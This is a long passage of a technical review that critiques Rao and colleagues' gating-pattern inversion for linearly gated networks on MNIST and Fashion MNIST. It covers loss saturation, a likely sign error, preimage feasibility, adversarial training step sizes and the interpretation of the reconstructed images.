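This happens because tanh is almost flat away from zero. At −3 it is −0.995, so a small change to the image barely changes the loss. A gate that is already right, with a pre-activation of 1, contributes more than eighteen times as much to the gradient as a wrong gate at −3.

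As a result, the search can miss an image that meets all the targets. For example, suppose a single pixel $x$ feeds two gates. The first has pre-activation $6x - 3$ and target +1, so $x$ must be above 0.5. The second has pre-activation $0.2x - 0.18$ and target −1, so $x$ can be at most 0.9. Any brightness between 0.5 and 0.9 meets both targets.

At $x = 0$, only the second gate is in the right state. The first gate pulls the pixel upwards with a strength of 0.007 times its weight of 6, or about 0.04. The second pulls it downwards with a strength of 0.44 times its weight of 0.2, or about 0.09. The pixel therefore moves to −0.1, where the first gate is further from its switching point and pulls even less. After 50 steps the pixel is at −5 and the first gate is still off. Clipping would not help, because the pixel would stay at 0.

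Long steps can make this worse. In a fully connected network on MNIST, a step moves up to 784 pixels at once. If a filter's weights all have magnitude 0.05, and every pixel moves by 0.1 in the wrong direction for its gate, one step changes the pre-activation by $0.1 \times 784 \times 0.05$, or about 3.9. A gate that started at its switching point would lose almost all its influence after that one step. In the convolutional networks from which Rao and colleagues took their images, a gate depends on at most 81 pixels, so with weights of the same magnitude the change would be only about 0.4. How often gates got stuck in practice depends on the actual magnitudes of the filter weights and biases.

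One could check the finished image by counting how many of the determined gates match their targets. A low count would mean either that the search failed or that no image meets the targets, and the loss alone isn't enough to tell which.

### The sign in the printed update

The update described so far subtracts the gradient. Rao and colleagues print it with a plus sign:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x)).$$

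With the loss as defined, this would raise the loss and drive every gate away from its target. In the two-pixel example, the first step would give (−0.1, 0.1) and the fiftieth (−5, 5), with the first gate off and the second on, which is the opposite of the pattern.

The plus sign in the printed inversion formula is most likely an error in the text. The formula has the same form as the one for the paper's adversarial attack, where a plus sign is correct because the attack is meant to raise the loss. The paper's description of the inversion makes sense only if the loss goes down.

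This is harder to confirm from the images. In a network without biases, the wrong sign turns the first image into its exact negative, with bright and dark swapped, and the negative of a 5 still looks like a 5. So a legible digit doesn't prove the program used the right sign. The paper doesn't link to code, and no corrected version seems to have appeared. Anyone repeating the experiment should subtract the gradient and check that the loss falls.

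### Searches that take gate changes into account

Searching for inputs to ordinary ReLU networks is also difficult because the gradient can change abruptly when a gate flips, and a direction that was improving the result may stop helping. Yu and Gao (2024), in *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks*, address this by adjusting the gates as well as the pixels during the search.

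The method gives each gate a variable between 0 and 1, where a value of at least one half means "on". A copy of the network uses these variables in place of its real gates, so the search can calculate whether switching a gate would improve the output. The variables may then differ from the gates that the image produces. A penalty on each mismatch pushes both the image and the variables towards agreement, and its weight grows as long as the mismatch persists.

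Their purpose is different from Rao and colleagues'. Yu and Gao's search chooses whichever gates serve the output best, while the inversion takes its gates from a class and keeps them fixed. But the penalty does the same job as the inversion loss, and with fixed targets and linear gates it amounts to

$$\sum_i \max\!\left(0, \; \frac{-t_i \, z_i(x)}{\lVert w_i \rVert_2}\right),$$

up to a constant factor. This is the sum, over the wrong gates only, of the distance from the image to the point where each gate would switch.

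It avoids both weaknesses described above. A wrong gate pulls equally hard at any distance from its switching point, and a correct gate doesn't pull at all. In the one-pixel example, the first gate would therefore pull the pixel from 0 up to that gate's switching point at 0.5 with no resistance from the second, and a small safety margin would move the pixel past that point. Dividing by the filter's length also stops large filters from dominating.

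Yu and Gao tested this division separately, on random networks, by trying to maximize their output. In a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units, leaving out the division barely changed the output (43.90 instead of 43.95). In a network with three hidden layers of 500 units, leaving it out lowered the output from 37,672 to 36,065, not far above the 35,807 reached with plain gradient steps. This fits their explanation that the sizes of pre-activations vary drastically between layers. It also suggests that the inversion loss, which has no such correction, could have the same problem.

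The method was also tested as an attack on image classifiers. On an MNIST network with standard training, projected gradient descent succeeded 96.78% of the time when each pixel could change by at most 0.2, and the new method did about as well. On an adversarially trained network, projected gradient descent succeeded on only 4.92% of the images, while the new method reached 27.93%. An attack that ignores gate changes can therefore make an adversarially trained network look much more robust than it is. However, each step of the new method took about 17 times as long on MNIST and about 6 times as long on a large network for photographs.

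This result doesn't carry over directly to Rao and colleagues' inversion. In a linear feature network, the filters stay the same when gates flip, so the gradient never changes abruptly. The risk of getting stuck comes from the tanh in their loss, and a different loss would remove that risk.

Other methods solve for the input exactly, one gating pattern at a time. In *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks*, Tong, Cai and Serra (2024) start from one gating pattern, within which the network is linear, and find the best input for it by linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear conditions. They then move slightly past the boundary into the next pattern and repeat until the result stops improving. They tested this method against Gurobi, a commercial solver that can in principle find the true optimum, by attacking 50 MNIST images with an hour for each attempt. Their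 method's result was better by at least 1% in 68% of cases, and Gurobi's was better by at least 1% in 30%. In 10% of cases, only their method found an adversarial example.

Solving a linear program at every step becomes slow in large networks, so in a follow-up, Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) return to gradient steps but add safeguards that the inversion lacks. After each step, they move the input back into the permitted range, which for pixels means clipping, and they keep the best input found so far. They also calculate how far the input can move before the next gate flips, and lengthen steps that would flip too few gates. Rao and colleagues' steps always move the pixels by 0.1, so there is no danger of them being too short, but the same calculation could be used to detect steps that are too long.

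With linear gates, the search from pattern to pattern is unnecessary. In a ReLU network, a gate left undetermined in an early layer makes the weights behind every later gate uncertain. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) describes an exact solver, Reluplex, that fixes units on or off one at a time and tests each partial pattern, which can produce an enormous number of cases. In a linearly gated network, each target is one linear condition on the pixels, $t_i (w_i \cdot x + b_i) > 0$, where $b_i$ is the constant that the biases contribute. Undetermined gates add no condition. A linear program with all these conditions, and with every pixel limited to between 0 and 1, would either return an image that meets every target or prove that none exists.

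## Does any input show the class's whole pattern, and is it the only one?

If the gates are linear, one can find out for certain whether any image matches a class's dominant pattern. Each determined gate restricts the matching images to a half-space, and every pixel must lie between 0 and 1. The images that meet all these constraints form a convex polytope, the many-dimensional version of a solid with flat faces. This polytope is the preimage of the pattern, and it can be empty, in which case no image matches.

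It is convex because pre-activations blend in the same way as images. If $x$ and $x'$ both match the pattern, then for any $\mu$ between 0 and 1

$$z_i(\mu x + (1-\mu)x') = \mu\, z_i(x) + (1-\mu)\, z_i(x'),$$

and a blend of two positive numbers is positive. So if an upright 5 and a slanted 5 both match, a blurred double exposure of the two matches as well.

The linear program that looks for a match is

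$$\max_{x,\,m} \; m \quad \text{such that} \quad t_i (w_i \cdot x + b_i) \ge m \;\text{ for every determined gate}, \quad 0 \le x_j \le 1.$$

A match exists if the largest possible $m$ is positive, but not if it is negative. Rao and colleagues' convolutional network has 4 × 128 × 28 × 28 = 401,408 gates for 784 pixels. Each gate depends on only a small patch of the image, so the program has about 16 million weights, which modern solvers can handle.

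### Partial patterns in ReLU networks

In an ordinary ReLU network, a pattern's preimage, the set of inputs that produce it, is guaranteed to be convex only if the pattern is complete, meaning that it fixes every gate. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) describes this convex set by using linear conditions on the pixels and all the units' values together to define a polyhedron, then projecting it onto the pixels.

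The set of inputs that match a partial pattern may not be convex. For example, the second-layer gate described earlier is on whenever two pixels differ by more than 0.3. The images (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) both turn it on, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), doesn't. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows the regions of a network with two layers of two units. Only eleven regions appear, although four units could in principle show sixteen complete patterns. A partial pattern that fixes one second-layer unit covers five of these regions, and their union need not be convex.

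Dominant patterns are nearly always partial, so in a ReLU network their preimages need not be convex either.

### Most patterns are impossible

There are $2^{401{,}408}$ conceivable patterns for 401,408 gates, a number with about 120,800 digits, but only a tiny fraction of them can occur. In a linearly gated network, each gate switches along a hyperplane, a flat boundary in the space of images. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) cites the classical result that $m$ hyperplanes cut a $d$-dimensional space into at most about $m^d$ pieces. Each piece corresponds to one gate pattern, so with 401,408 gates and 784 pixels, the maximum number of patterns that can occur has about 4,400 digits. A randomly chosen pattern would almost certainly match no image.

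Real images produced each entry of a class's dominant pattern, but the counting rule takes the majority one gate at a time, so no single example has to match the pattern on every gate. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) calls a list of zeros and ones an activation pattern only if some input produces it. By that definition, a class's dominant pattern may not be an activation pattern.

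Here is a case where it isn't. Take pictures with eleven pixels and a class with eleven examples. In each example a different pixel is white, at 1, and the other ten are black, at 0. The network has twelve gates:

$$z_i = 0.05 - x_i \;\; (i = 1, \dots, 11), \qquad z_{12} = x_1 + \dots + x_{11} - 0.9.$$

Each of the first eleven gates is on when its pixel is darker than 0.05, which happens in ten of the eleven examples, or 90.9%. The last gate is on in all of them. With $\lambda = 0.9$, all twelve gates therefore get the target +1. But no image turns on all twelve, because eleven pixels darker than 0.05 add up to less than 0.55, and the last gate is on only when the sum is more than 0.9.

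Adding up the pre-activations proves this. Their sum is $0.55 - 0.9 = -0.35$ for every image, so they can't all be positive. In a linearly gated network, every impossible pattern has a proof of this kind, in which some weighted sum of the conditions produces a contradiction. Helly's theorem, which Froese and colleagues use in one of their algorithms, limits how many conditions the proof needs. If a set of linear conditions on $d$ pixels has no solution, then some $d + 1$ of them already have no solution. The example needs all twelve conditions. For a 28 × 28 image, the proof needs at most 785, however many gates the pattern fixes.

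The inversion search produces a misleading image here. On the blank image, the last gate pulls each pixel up with a strength of 0.33, and the pixel's own gate pulls it down with a strength of 0.49, so every pixel gets darker through all 50 steps. The search ends with a uniformly dark image, with all eleven pixels at −5. This image meets eleven of the twelve targets, as does each real example, but every real example has a white pixel.

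Something similar could happen with handwriting. The stroke of a 5 runs through slightly different pixels in each example, so many single pixels are blank in more than 90% of fives, even though every five has some ink in the area. With ten or fewer determined gates, the problem can't arise at $\lambda = 0.9$, because each gate misses its target in fewer than 10% of the examples, so at least one example must meet every target. For $k$ gates, the same argument needs a threshold of at least $1 - 1/k$. With hundreds of thousands of gates and about 6,000 training images per digit, a gate would then count as determined only if every example agrees on it.

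If no image can produce the whole pattern, one can still look for the image that meets the most targets, but finding it is hard in general. The penalty adapted from Yu and Gao's method is much easier to minimise. It adds up the distances of all the wrong gates from their switching points. With linear gates, it is a convex function of the pixels, so a search with suitably shrinking steps approaches the lowest possible value from any starting image.

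### How many real images follow the pattern?

Geng and colleagues counted how many MNIST test images follow their own digit's whole pattern. They used fully connected ReLU networks with 256 units per layer and took the patterns from the training images. Their counts for all ten digits add up to the following totals, out of 10,000 test images.

| Threshold | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
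|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

At Rao and colleagues' threshold of 0.90, fewer than 8% of the images follow the whole pattern. The share is 14% for sevens but 2.7% for fives (24 of 892 images).

At least 24 real images follow each digit's pattern even at 0.90, so all of these patterns are possible. This doesn't show that the same is true for Rao and colleagues' convolutional network, which has hundreds of times as many gates. Each extra gate can lower the number of matching images but not raise it, though the number need not fall in proportion, because neighbouring gates often switch together. The same count would be easy to make on their network, and a single training image that matched the whole pattern would show that the pattern is possible. Rao and colleagues report neither this count nor the share of targets that their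 finished images meet.

### What a pattern can prove about the network's answer

Geng and colleagues wanted to use patterns as specifications, conditions under which the network's answer is provably correct. They checked the patterns with Marabou, a program that proves statements about ReLU networks or finds counterexamples. For the digit 1 and a threshold of 0.99, Marabou proved that the network classifies every possible input with this pattern as a 1. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84%) follow the pattern.

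The usual way to specify a class is to take a known image and allow small changes to it, which covers much less than a pattern does. When Marabou could change every pixel of one image of a 1 by up to 0.2, it found inputs that the network classified as three other digits. Limiting the search to inputs that also followed the 0.99 pattern removed all the counterexamples. With the looser 1.00 pattern, Marabou could rule out only two of the nine wrong digits.

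Geng and colleagues repeated this for seven MNIST images with known adversarial examples. When they added the 0.99 pattern as a condition, they ruled out every wrong answer for all seven images with pixel changes of up to 0.05, and for six of the seven with changes of up to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, no pattern existed at a threshold of 1.00. At 0.90, Marabou ruled out one chosen wrong class for three of seven images, with changes of up to 0.12.

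These proofs don't make the networks any harder to fool, because adversarial examples still exist outside the pattern and an attacker has no reason to follow it. The proofs also concern only the network's answer, so they don't rule out inputs that match the pattern but look nothing like a 1 to a person. This weakens Geng and colleagues' suggestion that the verified pattern could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1.

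They also tested whether one input can follow the patterns of two digits. At a threshold of 1.00, they could construct such an input for every pair of digits, so one image could match the patterns for both 5 and 8. At 0.99, they proved that no input follows two patterns. In some cases the proof is trivial, because one pattern requires a unit to be on and the other requires it off. But even if two preimages don't overlap, they can be very close together.

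### Smaller patterns that still fix the answer

A dominant pattern contains many gates that the network's answer doesn't depend on. In 2024, Geng and colleagues removed these from the patterns of an MNIST network with four layers of 256 units. They released one unit at a time, so that it could be on or off, and used Marabou to check whether the network still gave the right digit for every matching input. They left the unit free if the proof succeeded, and fixed it again if the proof failed or took more than five minutes.

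For the digit 0, this reduced the pattern from 751 units to 480, using 751 calls to Marabou. The share of test zeros that followed the pattern rose from 71.5% (the 2022 counts give 79%) to 98.8%. The pattern for 1 shrank from 745 units to 491, and the pattern for 4 from 712 to 506. A faster version, which released random groups of units, needed 33 calls for the digit 0. It ended with a pattern of 532 units, which 93.0% of the test zeros followed.

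They estimated that the region of matching inputs for the digit 0 grew by a factor of $10^8$. They measured it by stretching a box around a central training image until each side left the region, which is a crude method for an irregular shape. Spread evenly over 784 dimensions, that growth makes the box only 2.4% wider in each one.

More than a third of the units in the original pattern for 0 were therefore typical of zeros but not needed for the answer. Rao and colleagues' inversion gives every determined gate a target, so the unneeded gates shape the image as much as the ones that identify the class.

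VGG-19, a network that classifies photographs, is too large for such proofs, so Geng and colleagues estimated its essential units by picking those whose states in an adversarial example disagreed with the class pattern. The resulting patterns covered about 40% of each class's training images on average. They then made 100 adversarial examples for each covered image that the network classified correctly, and none of these examples followed the pattern. But the attacks were designed only to change the network's answer. An attack also designed to keep the pattern would be a harder test.

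### A matching image is never the only one

If an image meets every target and no pre-activation is exactly zero, a small enough change to any pixel leaves all the gates as they are. Every such image therefore has infinitely many other exact matches around it. These may all look the same to a person, so it is more useful to ask how different two matching images can be.

Without biases, inputs with the same gating pattern can at least have any brightness, because multiplying an image by a positive number $c$ multiplies every pre-activation by $c$ and changes no signs. This also holds in bias-free ReLU networks of any depth. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) point out in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* that the regions of these networks are cones with their tips at the black image. Dimming a 5 and an 8 to 1% of their contrast keeps their gating patterns, but the two images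 then differ by at most 0.01 in any pixel.

To compare two classes when the gates are linear, one could use a linear program to find the closest pair of images where one matches the pattern for 5 and the other the pattern for 8. The distance between them would quantify Rao and colleagues' impression that their 5 needs only a few changes to resemble their 8. But in a network without biases, this distance would shrink to zero for every pair of possible patterns, because both cones of matching images reach the black image, so the images would have to be compared at a fixed contrast. Rao and colleagues' equations include biases, which break this scaling symmetry, but only slightly if the biases are small.

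### Recovering an image from signs alone

Signal processing has a well-developed theory of a closely related problem, one-bit compressed sensing. The task is to recover an unknown vector $x$ from $\mathrm{sign}(Ax)$, the signs of many weighted sums of its entries. With linear gates and no biases, an image's gating pattern has this form, with the effective filters as the rows of $A$. *One-Bit Compressed Sensing by Greedy Algorithms* (2013) notes the same ambiguity of scale, so $x$ can be recovered only up to a positive factor, at best.

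The signs of random measurements can be enough to recover a vector accurately, apart from its scale. In *One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming*, Plan and Vershynin (2011) prove this for vectors of length $n$ with only $s$ non-zero entries, using $s \log^2(n/s)$ measurements up to a constant factor. Their linear program finds the vector with the smallest sum of absolute entries among those whose measurements have the right signs. An extra equation fixes the overall size of the measurements, since otherwise the program would return the zero vector.

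According to *On the Role of Normalization in Binary Iterative Hard Thresholding* (2026), recovering an image with $s$ nonzero pixels to within an error of $\varepsilon$ takes the signs of about $s/\varepsilon$ random Gaussian measurements, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a digit that covers 150 of the 784 pixels and an error of 5%, that is roughly 3,000 signs. Rao and colleagues' network has more than a hundred times as many gates. If its filters behaved like random ones, the complete gating pattern of a single picture would determine that picture almost entirely, except for its brightness.

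Trained filters are not random, however, and many may be nearly parallel, in which case they repeat the same information. The theory also assumes that all the signs come from one real vector, whereas a dominant pattern combines the gate states of thousands of images. Fixing more gates forces the matching images to be more alike, but also makes it more likely that no image matches.

Biases can resolve the ambiguity of scale. *One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation* (2014) proves that adding known, non-zero constants to random measurements allows recovery of a vector's length as well as its direction, given an upper limit on the length. For example, a gate with pre-activation $x_1 - 0.5$ turns off when the picture gets too dim.

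Binary iterative hard thresholding, the standard algorithm in this field, is similar to Rao and colleagues' inversion, but after correcting the image wherever a sign is wrong, it also sets all but the $s$ largest entries to zero before repeating. This zeroing would suit MNIST digits well, since most of each picture is black. Without it, the inversion can leave faint values in every pixel.

### What full activations leave open

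Even the exact outputs of a ReLU layer don't always determine the image. Each positive output gives an equation for the pixels, but an output of zero only gives an inequality. *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues, 2018) shows that the preimage, the set of images that give the same outputs, can be a single point, a bounded polytope or an unbounded region. It is a single point if there are as many independent equations as pixels. Otherwise, it is bounded only if moving far enough in any direction changes a positive output or switches on a unit that is off.

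Behrmann and colleagues tested this on the first layer of an MNIST network, which had 3,500 units. They assume that images that switched on at least 784 of them had a single-point preimage. Between 723 and 784 active units, some preimages were bounded and others weren't, and below 723 all were unbounded. In another network, with only 100 units in the first layer, they altered a picture of a 3 to look like a 6, and again to look like a 4, without changing any of the layer's outputs. The network therefore had to give all three pictures the same answer.

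A gating pattern determines even less about the input, because it replaces each equation with another inequality. The same test for boundedness applies. In a linearly gated network without pixel limits, whether a non-empty preimage is bounded depends only on the filters of the determined gates, not on the biases. If the preimage is unbounded, an unclipped search can keep making pixels brighter or darker without leaving it.

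It is much harder to decide whether a ReLU layer gives *every* image a different output. For it to do so, the active units' weights must determine all the pixels in every region of the input space. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding this is coNP-complete, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their best algorithm takes time that grows like $(d+1)^d$ for $d$ pixels, which is far too slow for 784.

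### What recent methods can guarantee

For ordinary networks, recent work offers only approximations or limited guarantees. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) treats the exact preimage of a set of outputs as intractable, so it uses linear upper and lower bounds on the network to derive an inner and an outer region. Every input in the inner region produces an output in the set, and the outer region contains all the inputs that do. The same bounds could apply to a partial gating pattern if the pre-activations of the chosen gates were treated as the output. An empty outer region would then prove that the pattern is impossible within the part of the input space under study.

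Wang, Valavanis and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches*, review methods for recovering an input from a network's output. Lifted methods treat each layer's values as separate variables and penalize disagreement with the layer before, so the search can adjust one layer at a time. They note that an inverse problem may have no solution, or more than one, or a solution that changes completely with a small error in the data. The usual remedy is to look for a plausible image that matches closely rather than exactly. For lifted inversion, Wang and colleagues cite convergence results only for single-layer networks with little noise.

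A method can also check each result after finding it. *Inverting Neural Networks* (Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods for finding an image that produces a chosen set of class probabilities. The first starts with a random image and uses a root-finding algorithm, which repeatedly solves a linear approximation of the network. The second works backwards through the layers, at each one computing an input that gives the required values and then adding a random vector that the layer's weights map to zero. Both run the finished image through the network and return an error if the output is wrong.

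On MNIST, the images Pattichis and colleagues generated scored at least 0.9 for the intended digit and at most 0.1 for every other. Images from a one-layer network somewhat resembled digits. Those from networks with two and six layers, and from two transformers, looked random, although one of the transformers classified 99.8% of validation images correctly. The researchers say the backward method generates all possible inputs for a given output, but it discards weak directions in the weights to keep the calculation stable, so it may miss some. It also requires activation functions that can be undone, which rules out ReLU, though they plan to extend it to ReLU networks using linear programming.

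## What did the images look like for standard and adversarially trained networks?

Rao and colleagues report recognisable images made from gates, whereas most of Pattichis and colleagues' images looked random. Gates from unaltered examples produced images that clearly resembled their class after either standard or adversarial training. With gates from attacked examples, the images from the adversarially trained networks still resembled the class, but those from the standard networks were noisy.

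### The networks and their accuracy

The images come from deep linearly gated networks with four convolutional layers of 128 filters each. A pooling layer averages their outputs over image positions, and a fully connected layer turns the averages into class scores. Rao and colleagues' diagram of the architecture labels one input as the actual image and the other as all ones. This suggests the value network received a constant input, although their equations include pixel values.

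They trained these networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, using either standard or adversarial training. For other measurements, they trained fully connected networks with four layers of 128 units each in the same ways. The table gives each network's accuracy on test images, in percent, before and after a 40-step projected gradient descent attack.

| Data set | Network | Training | Unaltered | Attacked, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | Attacked, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ |
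|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional | Standard | 98.4 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| MNIST | Convolutional | Adversarial | 97.5 | 88.9 | 78.9 |
| MNIST | Fully connected | Standard | 97.7 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| MNIST | Fully connected | Adversarial | 66.4 | 54.5 | 49.8 |
| Fashion MNIST | Convolutional | Standard | 88.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Fashion MNIST | Convolutional | Adversarial | 67.8 | 88.9 | 49.8 |
| Fashion MNIST | Fully connected | Standard | 88.6 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
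| Fashion MNIST | Fully connected | Adversarial | 62.6 | 48.3 | 40.2 |

The standard convolutional network on MNIST classified only about six of the 10,000 test images correctly when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.2. This shows that it is brittle by the distance measure, without relying on any reconstruction. Adversarial training lowered this architecture's accuracy on unaltered digits by less than one percentage point and made it far harder to fool. The adversarially trained version was still easier to fool than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which kept 89.3% accuracy against a longer attack with the same limit of 0.3.

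Adversarial training reduced accuracy much more on Fashion MNIST. The adversarially trained convolutional network misclassified almost a third of the unaltered pictures, compared with a ninth for the standard one. Any advantage in its reconstructions has to be weighed against this loss.

### Short attack steps

For adversarial training on MNIST, Rao and colleagues limit the change to each pixel to 0.3 and use 40 steps of 0.005. Their printed algorithm first changes each pixel by a random amount between −0.3 and +0.3. The steps add up to only 0.2, so if a pixel's change starts at −0.3, it can get no higher than −0.1, and the attack can't try +0.3 for that pixel.

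Other researchers have used longer steps on MNIST. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) sets the step to $2\varepsilon/40$, so 40 steps cover the range. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020), the steps add up to 2.5 times the limit. The last column of the table below gives the share of random starting points from which a pixel can reach a given end of the range.

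| Attack used in training, at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | Steps | Total movement | Starts that can reach a given end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | 40 × 0.005 | 0.2 | 33% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 40 × 0.01 | 0.4 | 67% |
| *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* | 40 × 0.015 | 0.6 | 100% |
| *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* | 15 × 0.05 | 0.75 | 100% |

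Suppose brightening a certain pixel always raises the loss. Steps that add up to 0.2 leave the pixel 0.17 brighter than in the original image on average, only slightly more than half the limit. In one case out of six, the pixel is still darker than in the original, because the random start darkened it by more than 0.2.

The network therefore trained against a weaker attack than the limit suggests. This could matter because 0.3 is close to the largest limit at which adversarial training works on MNIST. Training failed above 0.3 in the 2017 paper and above about 0.35 in the 2020 paper.

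Rao and colleagues don't state the step size for the attacks they used to measure test accuracy or to produce the adversarial gating patterns. If they used the same short steps for these attacks, a stronger attack could lower the 78.9% accuracy and change more gates. In one respect their attack is stronger than usual, because the printed algorithm limits the change to each pixel but doesn't clip the result to between 0 and 1. Black pixels, which make up most of an MNIST image, can therefore take negative values.

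The standard network's accuracy was already close to zero, so none of this makes its result look better. The uncertainty affects the adversarially trained network, whose gates might have been less robust to longer steps.

The paper gives no step size for the convolutional networks on Fashion MNIST. For the fully connected networks, it gives a step size of 0.1 in the text but 0.01 in the figure labels.

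### An accuracy that is probably a copying error

According to the accuracy table, the adversarially trained convolutional network on Fashion MNIST correctly classified 67.8% of unaltered pictures but 88.9% of pictures attacked with a limit of 0.2. An attacker may always leave a picture unchanged, so accuracy under the worst permitted attack can't exceed accuracy on unaltered pictures. Projected gradient descent sometimes misses the worst case, but it is hard to see how an attack could raise accuracy by 21 percentage points.

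The 88.9% figure appears twice more in the table, as the accuracy of the adversarially trained convolutional network on MNIST at the same limit and of the standard convolutional network on unaltered Fashion MNIST pictures. The 49.8% beside it, for a limit of 0.3, also appears for the adversarially trained fully connected network on MNIST. Either number could have come from the wrong row, so the true robustness of the Fashion MNIST network is unknown, and the comparison between the two kinds of training is more reliable on MNIST.

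### Four images for each class

Rao and colleagues reconstructed four images per class from each network, with the same search, threshold and number of steps each time. Only the target changed:

- the gates that are typically on or off in the original examples of the class,
- the gates that are typically on or off in attacked versions of those examples,
- gates that are typically on under attack but not in the original examples,
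- gates that, by their description, are typically on in both.

An attacked image of a 5 still counts as a 5 here, whatever class the network assigns it. The attack in the printed algorithm raises the loss for the correct class without targeting a particular wrong one, so a standard network could assign the attacked fives to several different classes. The adversarial pattern for 5 would then reflect whatever their gates have in common.

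The main text shows the digit 5 and the sneaker, and the appendix shows all ten classes of both data sets. Rao and colleagues describe the images as follows.

| Source of the target | Adversarially trained network | Standard network |
|---|---|---|
| Original examples | Clear resemblance to the class, with sharper and more distinct features | Clear resemblance to the class, but less sharp |
| Attacked examples | Resemblance remains, slightly degraded | Noisy |
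| On only under attack | "Framed images" that resemble no class | Similar to the image from attacked examples |
| On in both | Some resemblance to the class | Little resemblance to the class |

From the sharper images in the first row, they infer that adversarial training makes better use of the network's capacity. From the second row, they conclude that it keeps an attacker from switching on gates unrelated to the class. The contrast in the second row is the most informative of the four because both networks have the same kind of target and their images clearly differ. It also fits the MNIST accuracies, where the adversarially trained network still classified most attacked digits correctly and the standard network almost none.

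They base their claim about brittleness on the first row. They write that in the standard network, the image for 5 could be made to resemble the image for 8 "with less changes", presumably than in the adversarially trained network, though they don't say so. They conclude that one can easily turn the image that triggers the typical gates of a 5 into the one that triggers those of an 8, and that the standard network's representations are therefore brittle.

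Rao and colleagues discuss only this one of the 45 possible pairs of digits. They offer it as an example and don't say how many other pairs look equally close or whether any pair is closer in the adversarially trained network.

### What the last two targets contain

The third and fourth images have less in common with the first two than their descriptions suggest. Let $t_i^{\text{org}}$ and $t_i^{\text{adv}}$ be the targets of gate $i$ from the original and the attacked examples. As before, each is +1, −1 or 0, and $G$ is the on/off rule. The last two targets are

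$$t_i^{\text{only}} = G\big(t_i^{\text{adv}} - G(t_i^{\text{org}})\big), \qquad t_i^{\text{both}} = t_i^{\text{adv}} \cdot G(t_i^{\text{org}}).$$

If a gate is typically on for the original examples and off under attack, then $G(t_i^{\text{org}}) = 1$ and $t_i^{\text{adv}} = -1$. The first formula gives $G(-2) = 0$, and the second gives $-1 \times 1 = -1$. The table lists every combination.

| Original examples | Attacked examples | Adversarial-only target | Shared target |
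|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0 | +1 |
| on | undetermined | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 | −1 |
| off or undetermined | on | +1 | 0 |
| off or undetermined | off or undetermined | 0 | 0 |

The adversarial-only target never requires a gate to be off, because the outer $G$ outputs only 0 or 1. The images from original and attacked examples depend on both "on" and "off" gates, so the adversarial-only image lacks the contribution from subtracting the filters of "off" gates.

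"Only" is also too strong for this target. A gate that is on in 89% of the original examples and 91% of the attacked ones counts as undetermined in the first group and on in the second, so it gets the target +1 even though the attack barely affected it.

The shared target has a different problem in that it doesn't match the gate states the two groups share. In effect, it takes the gates that are normally on for the class and sets each to its state under attack. It therefore includes gates that the attack switched off, as gates that should be off in the image, and leaves out gates that are off in both groups.

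This affects how to interpret the standard network's fourth image. If an attack turns off many gates that are normally on for a 5, the formula moves the image away from the typical pattern of a 5 at each of those gates. Rao and colleagues infer from the image's poor resemblance to a 5 that original and attacked examples switch on very different gates. That may be true, but an image made only from gates that are on in both groups might look more like a 5.

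They also conclude from the framed images that, in adversarially trained networks, only the gates that are typically on in original examples are meaningful. But the images from attacked examples also use "off" gates, which the framed images don't, and this could account for some of the difference.

The frame may appear because an attack typically switches on the gates of one filter at every position in the image. The first step of the search would then add up copies of that filter from all positions. Interior pixels would all receive the same sum, making the interior uniform. Pixels near the edge would miss some of the copies, and their sum could have the opposite sign. With four layers of 3 × 3 patches, this border could be up to four pixels wide. Every class would produce a plain picture with a frame. Checking this would require a count of which gates the adversarial-only target contains,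 and the paper doesn't give one.

A cleaner comparison would split the adversarial pattern into two targets. One would keep $t_i^{\text{adv}}$ wherever it equals $t_i^{\text{org}}$, the other would keep it wherever the two differ, and both would be 0 everywhere else. Both targets could contain "on" and "off" gates, and they would add up to the full adversarial pattern. Rao and colleagues' two targets don't add up to it, because they drop every gate that is off under attack unless it was typically on before.

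### Judgements by eye

All these descriptions are the researchers' own visual judgements. They did not ask other people to identify the images or rate them without knowing which network they came from, and they report no similarity score. They measured overlap between the classes' gates, not between the reconstructed images.

Rao and colleagues also chose the method partly by how the images looked. They tried smoothing the image and the gradient with a Gaussian blur before settling on the plain steps, which they say gave good results. They report one accuracy for each network at each setting and no spread across repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the images would change if someone retrained the same network.

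Some simple measurements would strengthen the comparison. A separately trained classifier could label all the reconstructions to show whether the standard network's images are harder to identify. One could also scale the images of the 5 and the 8 to the same contrast, compute the distance between them in each network, and do the same for the other 44 pairs.

No one seems to have published a replication or extension of the image experiment since February 2025. Rao and colleagues suggest extending their analysis to larger models, such as transformers, and to other kinds of adversarial training.

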